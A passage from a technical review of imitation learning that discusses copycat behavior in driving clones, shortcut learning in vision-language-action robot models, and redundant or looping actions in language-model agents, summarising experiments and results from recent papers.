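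Wen and colleagues found such steps automatically by training a small network to predict each action from past actions alone. They then gave more weight to the steps it predicted badly. They tested the method on routes through dense traffic in the driving simulator CARLA. When clones received the car's speed, single-image clones completed 43 percent of routes and history clones completed 33 percent. Keyframe weighting raised the history clones to 43 percent, which only made up for the harm caused by adding the history. When clones did not receive the speed, they needed a history to judge it. Single-image clones completed 9 percent of routes, ordinary history clones 26 percent, and history clones with keyframe weighting 37 percent.

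Keyframe weighting needs only the recordings, but engineers have to choose the weights carefully. With too much weight on the keyframes, the car sometimes failed to stay in its lane. Mistakes in the recordings could also receive extra weight, because past actions don't predict them.

Chuang and colleagues divided the network into a memory module and a policy module. The memory module receives the recent images and learns to predict only how the action changes from one step to the next. This change is zero both when the car stands still and when it drives steadily, so the module can predict it without recording whether the car was moving. The policy module chooses an action from the current image and the memory module's output. In the test with frozen images, this design reduced the share of decisions that changed to stopping from 41 percent to 16 percent. Keyframe weighting reduced it to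 23 percent.

They also compared several methods in CARLA, again in dense traffic and without the car's speed. One was DAgger, in which the demonstrator supplies the correct action for situations the clone encounters.

| Method | Drives completed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Single image | 13.1 |
| History | 34.1 |
| History with adversary | 31.2 |
| History with keyframe weighting | 41.9 |
| History with memory module | 52.0 |
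| DAgger, with 150,000 answers from the demonstrator | 42.7 |

The adversary, keyframe weighting and the memory module all assume that the misleading cue is the previous action, so they would not help if the cue were a lamp or a bowl. DAgger doesn't rely on this assumption, but it requires a demonstrator who can answer a very large number of questions.

### Causal confusion or distribution shift?

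Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that these failures come from limited data and from networks that cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, rather than from confusion about causes. In de Haan and colleagues' tasks, the clone could observe everything that influenced the demonstrator. With unlimited recordings of every situation, a sufficiently flexible network would therefore learn the demonstrator's true rule, even with the previous action among its inputs. When the data or the network is too limited, the clone relies too much on the previous action, and feedback then multiplies its errors. If the clone brakes by mistake, that braking becomes an input at the next step and leads to more braking.

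A known result shows how much feedback can matter. If a clone is wrong on a fraction ε of recorded steps, it may make up to about *T*²ε errors in a drive of *T* steps. For the copying policy at the traffic light, ε is about 0.01 and *T* is 100, so the limit is about 100 errors, or the entire drive. With DAgger, the number of errors grows only in proportion to *T*ε, which is 1 in this example.

Spencer and colleagues also found that including the previous action in the input did little harm in several standard tasks. In MountainCar, clones scored −107.8 on average without it and −105.4 with it, compared with −99.6 for the demonstrator. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the average reward was 5,349 without it and 4,451 with it, but the results varied too much to tell whether the difference was real. They report that de Haan and colleagues' experiments also gave reasonable results with better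 optimization and different networks. However, they did not test cases where part of the situation was hidden, as it was in the copycat studies.

De Haan and colleagues agree with Spencer and colleagues that distribution shift is what makes a misleading correlation harmful. Spencer and colleagues accept that cloning could fail even with unlimited data if a cause of the demonstrator's actions were hidden from the clone. The two groups disagree mainly about whether the clone needs to learn which inputs are causes. Spencer and colleagues propose letting the clone practice in a simulator, then giving more weight to recorded situations that the clone encounters more often than the demonstrator did. They prove that this prevents the *T*² growth in errors if the demonstrator visited every situation the clone will reach. Their benchmarks were too easy to test the method, because ordinary cloning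 already did almost as well as the demonstrator.

The other experiments give some support to each side. De Haan and colleagues found that GAIL, a method that lets the clone practice in a simulator, performed about equally well on Hopper with and without the previous action. In CARLA without speed, training with keyframe weighting reached a lower unweighted loss on the training data than training on the unweighted loss directly. The ordinary clones had therefore not fully minimized their own loss, which suggests an optimization problem. But the clones still copied even though the CARLA recordings already included deliberate disturbances to the driving, which should have helped them learn to recover from errors.

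Feedback also can't explain every misleading cue. In the bookshelf task from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, the robot's actions had no effect on the background color that misled it. Feedback also doesn't explain why some large robot models tie their movements to a camera angle and neglect their instructions. These cases involve distribution shift, but not the feedback loop that Spencer and colleagues describe.

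A better test would keep the previous action among the inputs and change what the recordings cover. Experimenters could override the demonstrator's pedals at random moments and record how she responds, so that every combination of traffic light, pedestrian and previous action occurs often. They could then train increasingly large networks on increasing amounts of this data. If Spencer and colleagues are right, clones with and without the previous action should eventually perform equally well, and setting the previous action by hand should no longer wrongly change the clone's choice. If a gap remains with enough data and a large enough network, the clone is probably missing something that influenced the demonstrator. Collecting more ordinary recordings would be a weaker test, because the previous action would still almost always be the right one.

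*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a shortcut that more data cannot remove. When a robot makes a mistake, a human operator takes over, and a small network learns to correct the large model that controls the robot. The small network's target output is the operator's action minus the large model's action. If the small network also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action completely, and it then has to learn the operator's entire behavior by itself. The paper proves that this is the same learning problem as ordinary behavioral cloning.

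Even so, the proof is only weak evidence against Spencer and colleagues. With enough corrections, the small network could become a good clone of the operator. In practice it has only a few, so limited data is still part of the problem. The paper's solution is to withhold the large model's action from the small network. With this design, two hours of human data raised success on a real socket-insertion task from 10 to 53 percent.

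### Policies with longer memories

Most high-performing robot policies avoid the copycat problem by using only the current observation, but some tasks require memory. Torne, Tang and colleagues repeated the predictability test on diffusion policies in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025). Diffusion policies produce a movement by gradually refining random numbers. The researchers divided the error in predicting the demonstrator's actions by the error in predicting the policy's actions, so a ratio above 1 suggests copying. Older policies, which predict a single best action, had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies had ratios far below 1, often between 0.01 and 0.1.

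Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies rely too little on their past actions. The low ratio may partly reflect the randomness in how these policies choose actions, which also makes the actions harder to predict. To correct this, they train the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, which is almost the opposite of what the adversary does. Together with a more efficient way of training on long histories, this tripled the success rate of long-history diffusion policies on average.

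*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) later found less consistent benefits. All its basic policies predicted past actions, but longer histories did not always improve them. Torne and colleagues had also frozen the part of the network that processes images, but regarded this only as a way to save computation. In the later study, freezing it usually contributed to success, whether or not the policies predicted past actions. The two studies used slightly different versions of the method, which may explain some of the disagreement.

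*BPP* (2026) notes that a long history carries risks besides copying, because a long series of images contains many other irrelevant patterns. According to *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026), the BPP study showed that policies rely on such patterns when the recordings cover too few of the possible histories. This is close to Spencer and colleagues' explanation, but it also shows why collecting more data may not be practical. If only two things could happen at each step, 20 steps would allow more than a million histories. The BPP method instead uses a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, to select the few past images that show important events. Four such images would give only 16 combinations to cover.

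## Tests of large robot models

The best-documented fault in vision-language-action models, ahead of the copycat problem, is choosing a task from the scene instead of from the written instruction. On some standard benchmarks, a policy trained without instructions scores nearly as well as one trained with them. Researchers know much less about the useless movements these models copy from human operators.

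### How these models learn

Developers usually start with a vision-language model already trained on images and text, then add a module that produces movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes two such models, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from Nvidia. In π0.5, the vision-language part has about 3 billion parameters and the action module has 300 million.

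Both action modules learn by flow matching, used here as a form of cloning. Training mixes a short recorded movement *a* with random noise *n* to get *x* = (1 − *t*)*n* + *ta*, where *t* is a random number between 0 and 1. The module receives *x*, *t* and a representation of the images and instruction, and learns to predict *a* − *n*, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. To control the robot, the module starts from new noise and changes it step by step in the directions it predicts until it reaches a movement.

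The recordings come from many laboratories. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds over a million episodes. Developers often train a model on such a collection first, then fine-tune it on a smaller set for one robot and a few tasks.

### Why the scene can replace the instruction

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out that an operator typically repeats one task many times in a fixed scene. If every recording that shows a cabinet has the instruction "open the cabinet", a network can predict the movement from the image alone. Let *v* be the image, ℓ the instruction and *a* the action. Then

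I(ℓ; *a* | *v*) ≤ H(ℓ | *v*)

The left side measures how much the instruction helps predict the action once the image is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the image. When each scene has only one instruction, the right side is zero, so reading the instruction can't lower the cloning loss. If half the recordings of a kitchen counter came with "open the jar" and half with "put the jar on the shelf", the right side would be 1 bit, and a network that ignored the instruction would predict the movements badly.

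*LA4VLA* (2026) adds that images change throughout an episode, while instructions vary much less and don't match particular stages of the movement. The training data therefore contains far more varied examples of how images relate to actions than of how words do.

### Scores without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained the same kind of model with and without instructions and tested both versions on two collections of simulated household tasks, RoboCasa and LIBERO.

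| Benchmark | Success with instructions | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first four rows, the scene nearly always determines the task. LIBERO Goal uses the same objects for ten different tasks, and 9.8 percent is about what a policy would score by picking one of the ten at random.

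These results show that most of the benchmarks hardly test whether a policy follows instructions. A policy trained with instructions may still use them, and the policy that scored 97.4 percent on LIBERO Goal must have done so.

Another experiment by Lian and colleagues leaves the same question open. They trained models on varied recordings of real robots and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different. The model trained without instructions reached a fairly low training loss (0.13, compared with 0.08 with instructions) but almost never succeeded in the simulator. They regard this as key evidence that models learn a visual shortcut. However, the ordinary model, trained with instructions, succeeded in 55.2 percent of simulator trials, so it had apparently learned something from the instructions that the images alone did not provide.

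*Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) raises similar doubts about the benchmarks. The researchers removed half the blocks from a model's language network and fine-tuned what remained. On LIBERO, the reduced version of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 98.3 percent, while the full version scored 95.0 percent with the same training computation.

### When the instruction and the scene disagree

A better test combines familiar scenes and instructions in new ways. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes such a test, in which a simulated robot preparing coffee has to pick the upper or lower of two objects. Every object and position had appeared in training, so a wrong choice should not result from an unfamiliar movement. The table shows how often three models grasped the correct object. Guessing would give 50 percent.

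| Instruction refers to | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | Being-H0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top object | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Bottom object | 50% | 100% | 30% |
| Red object, placed on top | 70% | 5% | 95% |
| Blue object, placed below | 35% | 5% | 45% |

Being-H0.5 often grasped the upper object regardless of the instruction, but it chose the lower one in 30 to 45 percent of the trials that called for it. GR00T N1.6 followed "top" and "bottom" perfectly but almost always failed when the instruction named a color. Here the misleading cue was a word in the instruction. In training, "red" had accompanied a downward movement, and the model seems to have tied the word to that movement instead of to the object's color.

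The results for π0.5 are harder to interpret because it often stopped early. All the percentages in the table are multiples of five, which would fit 20 trials per instruction. If there were only 20, chance could explain all four of π0.5's scores.

In a second task, the robot packed a fast-food order. In training, it always packed a burger first and then either fries or a drink. When the instruction asked for fries and then a drink, the three models succeeded in 0 to 15 percent of trials, compared with 40 to 75 percent for the orders used in training. They tended to start with the burger anyway. They also relied on the number of burgers on the table to track progress. Training episodes began with two burgers, so one remaining burger meant that the first step was done. When a test began with a single burger, the models skipped it and reached for the fries.

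The researchers found a similar fault in a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations, some of which involved putting a lemon and then a mangosteen into a basket. When they left out the mangosteen, the robot put the lemon in the basket and then closed its gripper on empty air where the mangosteen should have been. This grasp fits the definition of a vestigial behavior because it was useful in the demonstrations and continued when there was nothing to pick up. Its contribution Δ is large for scenes with a mangosteen and zero for scenes without one.

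### Where the instruction acts

Wulff and Cangelosi investigated where in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 the instruction affects the predicted movement. They altered the instruction, then restored one layer at a time to its activity under the original wording (activation patching). If restoring a layer changes the prediction error a lot, that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement. They used 10,000 moments from LIBERO recordings and five kinds of alteration: synonyms, more general words, reversed directions such as "left" for "right", names of objects absent from the scene, and no instruction.

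Reversing directions had the largest effect in both models, and an empty instruction also had a strong effect. Naming an absent object had little effect. In GR00T N1.7, it made about as much difference as substituting a synonym. The noun may have added little because the scene already showed which object to pick up.

The instruction acts mainly in about the first ten of GR00T N1.7's 32 layers. In π0.5 its effects are more spread out, with peaks in the earliest layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12. To save computation, Wulff and Cangelosi estimated most effects from gradients and checked selected layers by actual patching. The estimates agreed closely with the patching results for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09), so the findings for π0.5 are less reliable.

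These measurements show that neither model ignores its instruction, but not that either interprets it correctly, because Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration. If "left" is changed to "right", a policy's predictions should depart from that demonstration whether it follows the new instruction or is only disrupted by it. Wulff and Cangelosi also cite earlier work by Bryce Grant and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned policies effectively relied on vision alone. The two findings are compatible if an instruction alters a policy's internal activity without usually changing which task it performs.

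### Fragmented data

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that pooling recordings from many laboratories often doesn't break the link between scene and task, because each laboratory contributes its own few scenes, camera angles and tasks. They analyzed 27 of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment and found that each was much less varied than typical image datasets and that the 27 datasets overlapped very little. The camera view can therefore reveal which laboratory made a recording, and so which tasks are likely.

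In a simulator, they also tested three policies trained on this collection. The instruction was to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in another dataset.

Xing and colleagues express the problem mathematically for two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no camera views. Within each dataset, task and view are independent. The normalized mutual information between task and view, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when each fully determines the other, is then

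4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* adds up the variety of tasks and the variety of views in each dataset, measured as entropy in bits. If each dataset has one task and one view, *C* is 0 and the result is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, every entropy is 2 bits, *C* is 8 and the result is one third.

But more variety only weakens the link between view and task. In both examples, the view still identifies the dataset with certainty, which rules out half the tasks and so gives exactly 1 bit of information about the task. Only overlap between the datasets can reduce that information, and Xing and colleagues prove that the link disappears when the overlap is complete.

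Researchers tested how training data affects a policy's reliance on camera angle by controlling the recordings used in LIBERO. One set of recordings paired certain camera angles with certain object positions, and a second set used different angles and positions. They then tested the trained policies with the pairings swapped. Widening the range of angles within each set, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced reliance on the camera angle in all three policies. One of these was π0, a predecessor of π0.5 that had already been trained on large robot datasets. Policies trained on the least varied data never succeeded on the swapped pairings.

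When each task had its own camera angle, increasing the number of angles from 2 to 10 reduced one model's success on new pairings of task and angle to zero.

In a similar experiment with a real robot arm, π0 learned one instruction with the camera in one position and a second instruction with the camera in another. The researchers scored, from 0 (never) to 1, to what extent it performed the task paired with the camera position instead of the task in the instruction.

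| Training data | Reliance on the camera position | Success on new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two instructions, one camera position each | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Plus a third object recorded from both positions | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus artificial images of each scene from the other position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object connected the two sets, although the first two instructions still had only one camera position each. These recordings also gave the policy more demonstrations to learn from, which could explain some of the improvement. The artificial images helped without any new demonstrations, so the extra demonstrations are unlikely to explain all of it.

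*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the swapped-view test with another model. The policy trained by ordinary cloning never completed the instructed task, and it scored 0.73 for doing the task associated with the view. Its failures therefore came mostly from choosing the wrong task rather than from performing the right one badly. The paper's remedy trains the policy to predict a summary of the near future that stays the same when the camera angle or lighting changes. This raised success from zero to 58 percent and lowered the shortcut score from 0.73 to 0.05. Part of the gain may come from the artificially altered images used for the remedy, because the ordinary clone was not trained on them.

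### Separating the instruction from the scene

Some methods instead change how a model is trained or how it chooses its movements. *CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates what the policy would do in the same scene with the instruction masked, then strengthens the part of the movement that the scene alone doesn't explain.

Let **c** be the direction that flow matching predicts with the instruction, and **u** the direction it predicts without it. The method splits **c** into a part parallel to **u** and a perpendicular part **p**, and the robot follows **c** + 2**p**. Suppose **u** is (1, 0), toward a brightly colored cup on the right, and **c** is (0.8, 0.3), because the instruction names a plate further forward. Then **p** is (0, 0.3), and the robot follows (0.8, 0.9), which points much more toward the plate. A second component removes from the network's internal activity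 features that are more prominent when the instruction is masked.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with π0.5 on four real pick-and-place tasks, using about 100 demonstrations and 100 trials for each. In familiar scenes, average success rose from 71.0 to 90.8 percent. In altered scenes, which included new backgrounds and objects, it rose from 23.5 to 75.8 percent. On LIBERO, where most scenes reveal the task, the method improved on their own baseline only from 97.0 to 98.5 percent.

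One result from the familiar scenes is more relevant to instruction following than the large gain in altered scenes. With several colorful objects on the table, π0.5 put the red cube on the yellow plate in 31 percent of trials, and the new method did so in 88 percent. In altered scenes, π0.5's success rate on one task fell from 100 percent to 0, but an unfamiliar tablecloth can make a policy fail even when it is attempting the right task.

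Lian and colleagues' remedy adds a term to the training loss that favors action features that make the instruction easier to guess than it is from the image alone. This raised the success rate in SimplerEnv from 55.2 to 66.5 percent.

### A correction module that relearns the whole task

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* proves that a small correction network can end up replacing the large model it is meant to correct.

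Let *b* be the large model's action, *h* the operator's action and Δ the correction (not the contribution Δ defined earlier). The robot performs *b* + Δ, so the training target for Δ is *h* − *b*. The error can be written in two ways:

Δ − (*h* − *b*) = (*b* + Δ) − *h*

The right side is the error of a policy *f* = *b* + Δ that clones the operator directly. If *b* is one of the correction network's inputs and Δ can be any function of those inputs, then *f* can also be any function of them. Each correction therefore corresponds to exactly one clone with the same loss, so the best correction is the best clone minus *b* for a training set of any size.

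Suppose the large model would move the gripper 5 centimetres and the operator moves it 3. The target is the difference between them, −2. The network can copy the 5 from its input with a minus sign, but it has to predict the 3 from the camera images, which is the operator's whole task.

The theorem assumes a loss that depends only on the error above, but the paper's training also penalizes large corrections, so the two problems are no longer identical. Even without being given *b*, a sufficiently powerful correction network could cancel the large model's action if the camera images and joint positions determine it, because the network could recalculate the action from those same inputs. Withholding *b* probably works because a small network trained on a few interventions can't easily do this.

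The experiments support the remedy more directly. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model alone succeeded in 57.5 percent of trials. Adding a correction network that received *b* reduced this to 40.0 percent. In many of the failed trials, the gripper hovered over the target and made small adjustments until time ran out. When the correction network did not receive *b*, the success rate was 95.0 percent.

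On the real socket-insertion task, the corrections raised success from 10.0 to 53.3 percent. Retraining the whole model with the same two hours of human data reached only 20.0 percent. Each figure comes from 30 trials, ten for each of three types of plug.

### A model controlled through prompts

The same paper tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that users could not fine-tune. The model output a target position for the gripper, and a separate program moved it there. When an operator intervened, the program added the robot's positions from before and after the intervention to the next prompt. On one task, putting a mug in a microwave, the success rate rose from 94.8 to 99.6 percent.

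The researchers chose this task and two others from LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, because π0.5 did especially badly on them when the camera angle or the robot's starting position changed. GPT-6 Astra's score shows that a model controlling a robot from images and text can do the task despite these changes. This makes it more likely that cloned policies fail because of narrow demonstrations and the way the policies learn from them.

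The instruction stayed the same throughout, so the score is weak evidence of whether GPT-6 Astra would choose the right task when the scene suggests another. The coffee test would measure this better. The method also can't yet replace cloned policies in work that needs continuous fine control, because the model responds too slowly. On a simulated task of attaching a camera to a tripod, prompting raised the model's success rate only from 0 to 50 percent.

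### Useless movements copied from operators

Nearly all these experiments concern irrelevant cues. The block-moving experiment in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* comes closest to counting irrelevant movements, but it measured total distance, jerkiness and time, and the researchers chose how many demonstrations to contaminate. No published study seems to have counted the separate pauses, detours and repeated grasps in ordinary operator recordings and then how many of them a policy keeps.

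Ordinary recordings contain a lot of wasted time. In the same paper, operators picked an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. The median time was 35.7 seconds when they controlled every part of the robot with hand controllers, and 16.7 seconds when a headset moved the base and head and software moved the waist. More than half the time in the slower recordings was therefore due to the controls, not the task. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) also attributes slow cloned policies to slow operators, and notes that researchers commonly speed up their demonstration videos by a factor of 2 to 10.

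Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried removing this wasted time in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*. They kept the path of each demonstration but changed its timing to match the pace of people moving a gripper by hand, which also removed pauses. A robot trained on the retimed demonstrations stacked cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02 and succeeded just as often, in 29 of 30 trials. About 40 percent of the original time was therefore not needed for success, although a new motion controller also helped the robot move faster.

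Training on only the fastest demonstrations worked badly. A policy trained on the fastest quarter of the cup-stacking recordings succeeded in 9 of 30 trials. With another dataset, the selected episodes were 1.5 times as fast as average, but the policy trained on them was only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on the full dataset.

Copying the operator's speed can also reduce success. In the pad-placing simulation, the correction network learned the operator's path but kept the large model's speed. When it also copied the operator's speed, the success rate fell from 95.0 to 77.5 percent.

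Some developers now remove idle movement before training. *CogACT2* (2026) describes a filter that removes periods when the robot stands still, while protecting important events, and also removes the return to the starting position at the end of an episode. Such filters have to be selective, because operators often slow down where a task needs precision. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) found that cloned policies tend to stall at these same points. It defines idling as a period longer than a set time in which the joints move less than a set amount per step. This definition would be enough to count pauses in both the recordings and the policy's behavior, but it would not distinguish useless pauses from careful ones.

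## Unneeded steps in the plans and actions of language-model agents

Useless steps are easier to count in language models than in robots, because a written plan or a log of tool calls consists of separate actions. Published rates range from under 1 percent of actions to about half, depending on the model, the task and the definition of useless. The best-supported cause is poor memory or poor use of memory. There is much less evidence on whether models copy useless steps from demonstrations.

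### Plans with a known shortest length

Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of labeled blocks, one block at a time. Picking a block up and putting it down count as two actions. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) generated puzzles whose shortest solution follows from a formula. In one of them, block 3 has to go on top of block 16, but seven blocks are stacked on block 3 and three on block 16. Removing those ten blocks takes 20 actions and moving block 3 takes two more, so a plan with more than 22 actions contains unneeded ones.

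Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote plans for solving four sets of puzzles. The table shows how many of its plans worked, and how many of those were as short as possible.

| Puzzle set | Puzzles | Valid plans | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal block, increasingly tall towers | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Height, towers and goal blocks all increasing | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| One goal block in every tower | 43 | 14 | 9 |
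| Two goal blocks in every tower | 50 | 18 | 5 |

The paper's abstract credits the models with "near-perfect precision" in tracking the optimum. That is true of the first two sets, but over all four, only 43 of 61 valid plans were the shortest. (The main text also gives a success rate of about 58 percent for the last two sets, which doesn't match the detailed results used here.)

LAMA, a conventional planning program that accepts a workable plan even if it isn't the shortest, had 60 seconds per puzzle. It solved only the easier ones, often with many extra steps. On a puzzle with 14 goal blocks, it used 94 actions, while Gemini used the minimum of 70. But on two puzzles with two goal blocks per tower, LAMA found the shortest plan and Gemini used 26 extra actions.

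In that last set, Gemini's longer plans mostly exceeded the minimum by 25 to 35 percent. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that Gemini falls back on a less efficient way of clearing towers. The shortest solution moves some goal blocks directly from their old tower to the new one. If Gemini puts these blocks on the table first, the extra step resembles a vestigial behavior, because setting covering blocks aside is the right method in the simpler puzzles.

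Gemini is unlikely to have copied these detours from its prompt, because the prompt's one worked example was an optimal plan, in which a block goes directly from one stack to another. Nothing in the puzzle was hidden, so the extra moves weren't needed to gather information. Training may have allowed them. If it rewarded every valid plan equally, it would not have directly discouraged extra moves, but these results can't test that.

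Earlier models also added steps to much smaller puzzles. In *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved every Blocksworld task they tried but included an unnecessary step in one. In Grippers, where robots carry balls between rooms, 90 percent of its plans worked and 70 percent were optimal, compared with 70 and 20 percent for the older GPT-4. In one Grippers task, o1-preview moved both balls out of the room where they already belonged and into the other one. This was an error by the first section's definitions because it made the result worse.

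### Redundant actions in a simulated household

An agent that has to explore can't always take the shortest route, so its useless actions have to be counted by a different standard. In *LAMB*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) call an action redundant if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task and prepares no later step. They judge it only by what the agent could have known beforehand. Opening a drawer to look for a bowl is therefore not redundant the first time, even if the drawer turns out to be empty. The counterfactual test from the first section gives the same answer if the situations it covers include every place the bowl might have been.

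One study divided redundant actions into five categories and counted them in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The last column gives the rates for LAMB, the study's own agent.

| Category | Example | Share of LAMB's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Re-observation | Looking again in a drawer already found empty | Most of the 16.40% total |
| Unnecessary search | Opening more drawers after finding the bowl | The rest of the total |
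| Unnecessary manipulation | Removing an object from its correct place | 0% |
| Failed retry | Trying a locked door again without getting the key | 0% |
| Repeated operation | Reheating food that is already hot | 0% |

LAMB is an 8-billion-parameter model that stores its history as a fixed set of learned numbers. Another agent, PABU, keeps a written summary instead. PABU had a redundancy rate of 34.10 percent, and failed retries alone made up 20.06 percent of its actions. Qwen3-8B, the model LAMB is built on, had a redundancy rate of at least 49 percent without training on the task.

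These rates depend heavily on the environment. LAMB's rate was 0.94 percent in Crafter, a survival game, and 9.45 percent in ScienceWorld, which simulates experiments. PABU's rate in ScienceWorld was lower, at 4.66 percent, but Ding and colleagues point out that it also solved fewer of those tasks and often stopped before reaching the stages where redundant actions tend to accumulate. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean longer episodes. PABU averaged 13.21 actions per ALFWorld task, slightly fewer than LAMB's 13.91.

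Ding and colleagues attribute PABU's failed retries to its memory, because a written summary tends to record that the agent tried something but not that it failed. To test what LAMB and PABU each retained, they replayed identical episodes and trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's memory which of four observations the agent had made eight steps earlier. The classifier was right 98 percent of the time with LAMB's memory and 25 percent of the time with PABU's, which is chance. A language model reading PABU's summaries did only a little better, at 33 percent on a similar test.

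Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the untrained Qwen3-8B received the entire history and still had the highest rate. LAMB also learned to imitate expert actions, which may have taught it to avoid waste. Measuring redundancy in the expert recordings would show whether any of LAMB's remaining 16.40 percent could have come from them.

### Repeating a call that has already been answered

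*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that solve problems by calling software tools, uses a narrower definition that a program can check. An action is a loop if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result.

Long histories don't always fit into a model's input, so many agents periodically replace older steps with a summary. On the CodeGym benchmark, Qwen3-8B looped at least once in 29.0 percent of tasks when it could see its full history, and in 57.3 percent when it had summaries of older steps instead.

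To find out why, Chen and colleagues took 300 summarized histories and made two versions of each, with and without the record of the most recent tool call. They sampled the agent's next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3 percent of samples when the record was present and 48.8 percent when it was missing.

This intervention is strong evidence that forgetting causes loops. It is also evidence against simple copying from the context, since an agent that imitated its recent actions should repeat a call more often when the record is present. A history that already contains several repeats might increase repetition, but this experiment didn't test that.

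But agents also repeat calls whose exact text is still in their context, as Qwen3-8B did in a quarter of the runs with summaries. Agents given summaries that listed past actions still looped in 52.0 to 62.7 percent of tasks. Chen and colleagues also tried a program that blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result. In 71.3 percent of tasks, the agent still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the program.

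Agents fail more often in runs where they loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48 percent of runs with a loop and 12 percent of runs without one. Some of this difference may exist because hard tasks cause both loops and failures, so the difference doesn't measure the harm done by looping.

### Training loops away

DeLoop trains an agent on its own mistakes by pairing each looping action with the first later action that is different and doesn't loop, if there is one. Training then raises the probability of the later action relative to the looping one, given the history just before the loop. The method doesn't use information about whether the agent solved the task.

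Chen and colleagues compared this with other ways of training Qwen3-8B, all tested with summaries.

| Training | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Cloning runs that solved the task | 42.7% | 21.3% |
| Cloning only the actions that ended loops | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for loops | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% |

Cloning successful runs left many loops, as we would expect from the section on training if some of those runs contained loops. Cloning only the better actions worked less well than a penalty, which is more surprising because fresh demonstrations without a habit weakened it fastest in the earlier calculation. But that calculation concerned one habit in one kind of situation, and an agent can loop in many situations that the training examples don't cover.

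After DeLoop training, the average number of steps per task fell from 15.00 to 4.67 while the success rate hardly changed. Most of the original steps were therefore unnecessary for the overall success rate. They were not necessarily all redundant, because the trained agent may stop sooner on tasks it would have failed anyway. The success rates of two larger Qwen models rose by about 7 percentage points after the same kind of training, so their loops had probably used up steps that could have been useful.

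### Repetition in successful coding runs

Agents that learn from recordings containing loops might learn to loop. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, tested the effect of such recordings on agents that fix software bugs. A weaker student model began each job, and a stronger expert model took over partway through. The researchers kept only the runs whose final code passed every test, then trained the student to imitate the expert's part.

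Some of these successful runs were still very repetitive. Lauffer and colleagues removed runs that contained the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive commands to read files. This filter removed 8.46 percent of runs with a 7-billion-parameter student and 3.63 percent with a 32-billion-parameter student. Because the filter catches only extreme repetition, these figures probably understate how many runs included unneeded actions.

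A small share of runs can supply a larger share of the training examples. Suppose 8 of 100 runs have 60 actions each, including 40 repetitive file reads, and the other 92 have 20 actions each. The repetitive reads make up 320 of the 2,320 actions, or 14 percent. The cloning loss gives each repetitive read the same weight as the action that fixes the bug.

Training on the unfiltered runs gave worse results than training on the filtered ones. The smaller student solved 13.3 percent of test problems before any of this training, 11 percent after training on the unfiltered runs, and 17 percent after training on the filtered ones. The larger student solved 36.4 percent without the filter and 40 percent with it.

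Lauffer and colleagues' analysis of failures doesn't clearly support their conclusion that repetitive runs reinforce repetitive behavior. They used GPT-5 to classify the larger student's failures. Among runs that ended without a proposed fix, GPT-5 classified 51.2 percent as stuck in a loop when training had included the repetitive runs and 53.7 percent when it hadn't. Runs without a proposed fix were also less common when training had included the repetitive runs.

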